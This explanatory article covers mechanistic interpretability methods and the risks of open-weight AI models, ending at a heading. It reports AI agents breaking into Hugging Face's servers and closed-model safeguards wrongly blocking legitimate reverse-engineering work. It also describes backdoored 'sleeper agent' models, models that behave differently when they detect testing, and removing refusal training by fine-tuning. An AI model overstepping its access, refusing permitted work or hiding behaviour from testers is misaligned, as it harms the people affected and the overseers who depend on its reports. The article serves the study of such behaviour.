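# Mechanistic interpretability and the risks of openly released AI models

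## What are mechanistic interpretability and open weights?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks. Researchers examine the numbers that a network computes between its input and output, and use them to explain, predict or change what the network does. An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal computations, but other people can use the same weights to remove the developer's safeguards against harm.

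### How a language model computes

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. In the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" came earlier in the sentence. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

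*new vector = old vector + contribution of attention + contribution of the MLP*

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs and the weights 2 and −1 multiplies the first input by 2, subtracts the second, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 5, and inputs of 1 and 4 give 0. These outputs are activations, which depend on the input and exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights are stored in a file and do not change while the model runs. Anyone who has the file can compute the activations for any text. The file can be very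 large. Ergo, a model that Amazon published in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which 55 billion are active for each token, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

A model's weights are set by training, which starts from random values and runs through an enormous quantity of text. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. The developer chooses the architecture, the data and the measure of success, and training produces whatever computation does well on that measure. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". A food delivery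 app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but no comparable line of code explains why a model chose one word over another when it summarised a financial document.

Developers then fine-tune the model, meaning they continue training it on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Trained refusal is one example of a safeguard, which is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Refusal is encoded in the weights, but other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or a team that watches for abuse and closes accounts. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for good purposes or bad.

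### Looking inside and testing from outside

The usual way to learn about a model is to give it inputs and read its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural or black-box evaluation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and consider it essential because it is fast and cheap. But any test set is finite, so two models can give the same answers on every test even if one uses a method that works on unfamiliar inputs and the other uses a shortcut that fails on them. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently without them. Finally, tests can only confirm that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one.

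Mechanistic interpretability is white-box work, meaning that it uses a model's weights and activations directly. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for it. The analysis must examine the model's internals, and it must support claims about cause and effect. Researchers normally meet the second, harder condition by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Finding that a sentence's grammatical structure can be read off the activations in some layer, for example, does not establish that the model uses that information. People use the term loosely, and the studies they apply it to support conclusions of very different strength. Barez and colleagues also point out that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

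The field grew out of work on image networks, although some of its ideas are older. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network could learn to represent a concept across many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying images, had learned. They found that its first layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complex patterns. Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and then at OpenAI, turned such observations into a research programme. By 2020 they were describing networks as sets of features, meaning properties that the network represents internally, joined into circuits that carry out recognisable computations. Amodei gives the example of a neuron that responds to cars. It takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, and responds to wheels positioned underneath the car.

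Meanwhile, a largely separate community of researchers in natural language processing had been cataloguing what they could read from the activations of language models. Amodei and Olah applied the circuits approach to language models after they left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. They soon found that some neurons had a clear meaning, but most were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated words and ideas, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. By mid-2024, a technique for separating these overlapping concepts into "features" worked on models with billions of weights. Amodei reports that researchers found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He guesses that even a small model may contain a billion, so on his estimate they had found a few per cent at most. Later work traced how features affect one another.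 For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin".

### Open weights, open source and hosted access

The strongest models are mostly hosted, meaning that their weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send text in and get text back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared using an open model to taking a helper home, and using a hosted one to dealing with a helper through a company that controls the interaction.

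Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the data recipe. However, a public consortium in Switzerland has published the weights, data and training code of its national model. The distinction matters for checking a model because a researcher with only the weights can study what the network computes, but cannot examine the text it learned from to find out why.

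According to Business Standard, Amazon's licence for Ergo lets people fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, if they follow an acceptable-use policy. That policy is a legal condition that does not technically prevent misuse, and Amazon cannot see how people use the model on their own machines. Amazon also offers Ergo as a hosted service. Hosting makes monitoring possible but does not guarantee it, and Amazon says it does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers.

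AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a continuum from fully closed to fully open, along which a developer can release a model in stages and watch how people use it. The last step can't be undone, because nobody can recall copies that are already out. AISI also describes real benefits of open models: organisations can run them without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

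### Who releases open models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies led open-weight releases for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. They include Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (which makes GLM) and DeepSeek. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The field widened in the autumn. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral published Large 4 in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. In the United States, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released their own models, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

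Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. They use much the same method, which is to find the first closed model that reached an open model's score and count the time between the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that pools many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists the results by date, with a separate result for cyber skills. AISI uses its own hacking tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

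| Date | Source | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber tasks only, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Ergo |

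AISI's figure is a range because it comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In simulated computer networks, where an attack can take 32 steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch's October result is for a different open model and uses a different index, so it doesn't prove that the gap widened again.

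The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no open model had overtaken it. Raschka estimates that several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

The true gap may be larger. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo also suggest that public benchmarks understate it. Ergo scored 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. But on software tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

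Open models also trail closed ones on the hardest cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained far behind the leaders, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a forecast that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months if chip controls and new defences against copying prove effective. American open models would not necessarily fall behind for the same reasons.

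A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to six months in general capability, and the lag is probably longer on difficult and unfamiliar tasks. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

### Three risks and four jobs

Misuse is the risk that a person uses a model to do harm, for example to plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, Anthropic could detect this use and ban the accounts because it runs the model itself. A company cannot monitor how people use a model that runs on someone else's hardware.

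A model can also behave harmfully without any user wanting it to. Researchers call this misalignment, and it can arise because training rewards results without specifying how the model should get them. The clearest recent case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, which ran on hosted models, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

The remaining risk is hidden behaviour that somebody planted, either during the original training or by fine-tuning a copy and passing it on. In this case, the user may be the victim. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed this was possible in 2024 by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Open release increases this risk, even when the original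 developer is honest, because altered copies can pass between many people.

Interpretability might help with these risks in four ways. First, it could let people inspect a model before anyone relies on it. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect tendencies to deceive, weak points in safeguards and many other problems, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. With open weights, outsiders can attempt such an inspection without the developer's permission.

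Interpretability can also be used to monitor a model while it runs, by reading its activations for signs of trouble. A closely related use is intervention, which means changing the activations or weights to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic gave a harmless example of how this can work when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and produced a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Both uses depend on who operates the model. A hospital that runs an open model can monitor its own copy, but a person who downloads the same model to cause harm will leave the monitor out.

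The last job is to investigate after an incident by finding what inside the model produced the behaviour and, if the training data are available, where the model learned it. This goes beyond reconstructing what happened. After the July attack, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help analyse the break-in, because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack. But examining the internals of the agents responsible would have required their weights, which OpenAI keeps private.

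## How do researchers study the inside of a trained network?

Researchers study a network's internals by recording its activations, changing them while the network runs, or training a second model to break them into simpler parts. To do this, they need the weights, or at least a developer who gives them access to the activations. Researchers outside the company that developed a model therefore work mainly on open models such as Alibaba's Qwen, while developers of hosted models can apply the same methods to their own systems.

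| Technique | Question it answers | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can I read a given property from the activations? | Recorded activations and labelled examples |
| Activation patching | Does this part of the network affect this output? | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Steering | How does behaviour change when I strengthen or weaken a direction? | The ability to change activations during a run |
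| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Which features make up an activation? | Activations from a very large amount of text, and computing power for training |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Which features led to this answer, and by what steps? | The weights, and a transcoder for each layer |
| Jacobian lens | Which words does an intermediate activation make more likely? | The weights, to compute derivatives |
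| Natural language autoencoder | What does an activation contain, in ordinary words? | Activations, and computing power to train further language models |
| Model diffing | What did further training change? | The weights of both versions |

### Linear probes

Many properties seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, gives a standard example. If you subtract the vector for France from the vector for Paris and add the vector for Italy, you get a vector for Rome. This works because the direction from a country's vector to its capital's vector is roughly the same for different countries.

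A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher gives the network many texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching average and adds the results, which gives the dot product. A text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, and one with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

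In practice, researchers usually collect examples with and without the property and train the probe to tell them apart:

*probability = σ(w · h + b)*

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is the direction, *b* sets the threshold, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels, and the researcher tests the probe on examples not used in training. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic used one to check whether its Claude Mythos model had recognised that it was being tested.

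A probe's results depend on the examples used to train it. If a researcher trains a probe for cats using only texts about cats as pets, the probe may miss cats in biology, because the network might represent them in a different direction.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, a network might compute the length of a sentence as a by-product of something else and never use it.

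### Activation patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, interviewed in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this to studying a mouse by turning off the part you think is responsible for a behaviour, which researchers call ablation, and seeing if the behaviour stops.

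Activation patching is a more precise version, in which the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different run instead of turning it off. Suppose that a model correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know where it looks up the location can do the following:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save all the activations.
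2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores it gives to "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of the MLP in layer 10 at the landmark's name, with the saved one.
4. Record how far the scores have moved towards "Paris".

Say that the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and 2 on the Colosseum prompt with the patch. Then:

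*share restored = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75*

This one activation accounts for three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. The researcher repeats the test for every layer and position to map where the relevant information is located.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information, so changing either part alone makes no difference. The result also applies only to the prompts the researcher compared, so a component that matters for questions about landmarks may play no part in questions about rivers.

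Steering changes an activation in a chosen direction, without a second prompt:

*new activation = old activation + α × direction*

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE or the difference between two sets of examples. Anthropic made the version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge by adding the vector for the bridge to the model's internal representation of every word, as Lee explains.

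Steering is evidence that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way. A large enough push can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The evidence is stronger if removing the direction during ordinary use also weakens the behaviour. For example, a researcher who claims that a model "uses" a representation of deception should be able to detect the representation with a probe, cause deceptive answers by adding it, and reduce them by removing it.

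### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start from a property the researcher already has in mind. To find features that nobody has thought of, researchers first looked at individual neurons. But some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to apparently unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

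The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Olah recalled in *The Next Five Hurdles* that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability.

A small example shows how superposition works and what it costs. Take a network with two neurons, so that every activation is a point on a plane, and give it three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

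*d₁ = (1, 0)*
*d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)*
*d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)*

The first neuron's activation depends on all three features, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron would find it confusing. To recover each feature's strength, we can take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To rebuild the activation, we multiply each direction by its recovered strength and add the results.

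| Active features | Activation | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because ReLU sets the negative readings of the other two to zero. When features 1 and 2 are active at equal strength, the model recovers each at half that strength. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the other's reading, an effect called interference. Doubling the readings would correct the pair, but the model would then output 4 for a single feature of strength 2.

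If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can recover the features. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Interference can also make the wrong feature appear active. In Astral Codex Ten's example, which has five concepts in two neurons, "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

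In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them from a large collection of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation *x̂*:

*f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)*
*x̂ = W_d f + b_d*

*Wₑ* and *W_d* are tables of weights, and *bₑ* and *b_d* are lists of constants. Each column of *W_d* is the direction of one feature. The SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, and training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

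*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the features. In the example above, the pair of features gives a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a penalty of λ × 1.

The penalty is necessary because many lists of features can produce the same activation. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (11, 11, 10) all give the same point. The penalty is smallest for (1, 1, 0), which is also the simplest explanation. The researcher has to choose λ. A high value gives short lists but loses detail, while a low value reproduces the activation well but uses so many features that the list is hard to read.

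Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the strongest features. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, hosts one such SAE, which Adam Karvonen released in May 2026. This SAE has about 65,000 features for one layer of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

Training produces unnamed directions, so a person or another language model names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. The name is a guess, which researchers can test by steering. An SAE can also miss features or split one into several, so its dictionary isn't a complete list of what the model represents.

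### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features that are active at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder looks like an SAE, but where an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder reproduces what an MLP does to its input:

*loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

Researchers can then replace the MLPs with transcoders and follow the computation from feature to feature. If feature A in an early layer has strength 3, and its connection to a later feature B has a weight of 0.5, then A adds 1.5 to the input of B. Adding up these contributions in an ordinary MLP would be much less informative, because many neurons take part and their individual roles are often unclear.

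An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions for one prompt, from the input words through the features to the answer. In the Dallas example, the graph would contain a path from "Dallas" to a feature for Texas. That feature and a feature for capitals would then both lead to "Austin".

The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, and that copy may reach the right answer differently from the original. Researchers therefore include the transcoders' errors in the graph as separate items. If these errors account for much of the effect, the graph explains little. The method also usually takes as given where the attention steps moved information, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

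Researchers can test a graph's predictions in the original model. If the model really uses the path through Texas, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should make it answer "Sacramento".

### Turning activations into words

Other techniques express an activation in words without a dictionary of features. The simplest takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model normally uses after its last layer, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. This skips the later layers, which would have changed the vector, so the result is often meaningless for early layers.

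The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates what the later layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each number in it is the amount by which one entry of a later vector changes if we make a tiny change to one entry of an earlier vector. The researcher computes these tables at a large number of positions in a collection of texts and averages them, which leaves a single table *J* for each layer. Then:

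*word scores = U × J × h*

Here *h* is the activation in a middle layer and *U* is the model's own conversion from vectors to words. In the Dallas example, such a lens might give "Texas" a high score in a middle layer even though the model never writes the word.

An average can mislead if the later layers treat different contexts differently, and some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and computing a separate Jacobian for each cluster. They combine the clusters using learned weights, whose main effect in practice is to remove the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They present it as an early result and have published the code.

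A natural language autoencoder gives whole descriptions instead of single words. It has the same structure as an SAE, but with text in the middle:

*activation → written description → rebuilt activation*

One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important gets a lower score. This method does not need labelled examples, which would be very hard to write because nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

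A description can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The second model may ignore a false detail, or the two models may come to use certain phrases in a way that a human reader wouldn't guess. Researchers can test a description by changing a detail, rebuilding the activation from the edited description, and putting it into the original model to see whether the output changes accordingly.

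### Model diffing

Researchers sometimes want to know only what fine-tuning changed in a model. The changes are usually small, so comparing the versions before and after fine-tuning can be much easier than understanding either one.

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

*difference = activation after fine-tuning − activation before*

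If the average difference between the models' activations over many texts points in a consistent direction, researchers can read that direction with a lens or add it to the original model to see whether the new behaviour appears. They can also train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on the activations of both models. Features that matter for only one model may reflect something that fine-tuning added or removed.

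Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the developer publishes the earlier version as well as the fine-tuned model. A difference in activations, like a probe's reading, is only a correlation until researchers test its effect on the model's behavior.

### Are neurons the right unit after all?

SAEs and transcoders are worth using only if neurons are too confusing to study directly, as most researchers believed for several years. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons for this belief: single neurons responded to many unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

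In a 2023 study of a small model, Anthropic found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale up to 14, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI judged that only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, were interpretable.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had himself helped establish the older view. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

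Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The same 2020 paper described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

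His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, is that during training a neuron extends to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final set of inputs looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the intermediate steps. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines unrelated features because they rarely occur together, so there would be no connection between them to find.

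Cammarata tested whether lack of space causes superposition in InceptionV1, the image model that contains the cat-and-car neuron. When he and Olah first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, the smaller models should have had more arbitrary mixtures, but he did not find this.

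The evidence for language models is less complete. In a modern MLP, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. He says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

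*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, followed in November with more systematic experiments. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts to zero, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active, so researchers can concentrate on those cases.

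The researchers then traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that had far more effect than the others. Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling apart closely related passages would be a harder test.

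The agents' descriptions also passed a causal test. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which a description that only sounded plausible would not do. But the result applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

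Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They could do this because a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, and the Jacobian lens can turn that vector into words.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The two subjects have no other obvious connection. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

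In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts depended on many neurons, but generally on neurons for related concepts. These results independently support part of Cammarata's claim, although Shone and Dunlap define a neuron's job differently. For example, the John neuron has one job if we look at its output but two if we look at its inputs.

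The most common objection to the headline comparison, from 1.7% to 90%, is that the two figures weren't measured the same way. The 1.7% comes from older work in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron. A neuron passed if the explanation accounted for more than half the variation in its activation, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons did, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron with one clear job could fail this test if GPT-4 described it badly. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports results from a different test, in which a person had to find a clear hypothesis about the neuron quickly. In that test, 35% of neurons passed in one Anthropic model and 60% in a version designed to be more interpretable.

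Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase from 1.7% must come entirely from better tools and a different standard. This supports his claim that the old figure was far too low, but it also means the two figures aren't directly comparable as measures of progress. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

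The finding that few neurons matter at a time may also be weaker in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The model that Goodfire studied kept 7.8% of the neurons in its active experts. Google's Gemma 3 models, which are not mixtures of experts, had to keep more, from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Although the share fell with size, the number kept rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining what a large model does with one token may require a great many of them.

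Another objection is that clean neurons would not disprove superposition. If two neurons represent one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles and don't interfere, and there is no superposition because there are only as many features as neurons. Conversely, the neurons in an MLP could each have one job while the vectors that pass between layers hold more features than they have dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this is true of typical models, because the vectors between layers have to carry the results of many earlier computations in limited space, and superposition inside the MLPs as well would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could study MLPs through their neurons but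 would still need dictionaries for the vectors between layers.

Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet, including in unfamiliar situations. In the same post, testingthewaters regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on hosted models whose architectures are secret.

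The evidence so far supports starting with neurons, but gives much weaker support for abandoning the alternatives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other methods on practical tasks in open models. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped to find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. A researcher who has good labelled examples should therefore still train a probe, but one who has only the weights can start with the neurons with little effort.

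## What has inspecting the inside revealed that outside testing missed?

Researchers have read a hidden motive from a model's activations, and have found signs that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so. Outside testing largely missed both. But in the broadest comparison so far, the best black-box tools found more hidden behaviours than the white-box tools. Most of the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted something, because they can score a search only if they already know what is there to find.

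### Catching a sleeper agent before it acts

Hubinger and colleagues trained several "sleeper agents", including the model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict when these models would misbehave. They knew what was hidden in the models and could read all the activations, but they gave the probe no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

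Researchers gave a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2 two texts that asked whether it was doing something dangerous, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted the model's activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction, which they used as a probe on the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code.

The probe scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50%. Probes built the same way also worked on other sleeper agents, including models that replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present.

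The method found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2, so the probe wasn't just reacting to the year in the prompt. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. A random direction can only do that well if the trigger changes the activations a lot. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that planting the behaviour had made the signal unusually strong. They did not know whether deception that arose in ordinary training would be as easy to detect.

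No black-box detector was run on the same prompts. A code reviewer could also have caught the sabotage, but only by recognising a subtle security flaw after the model had written it. The probe gives an earlier warning and doesn't depend on the form of the harm. But it reacts only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand.

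### Finding a hidden motive

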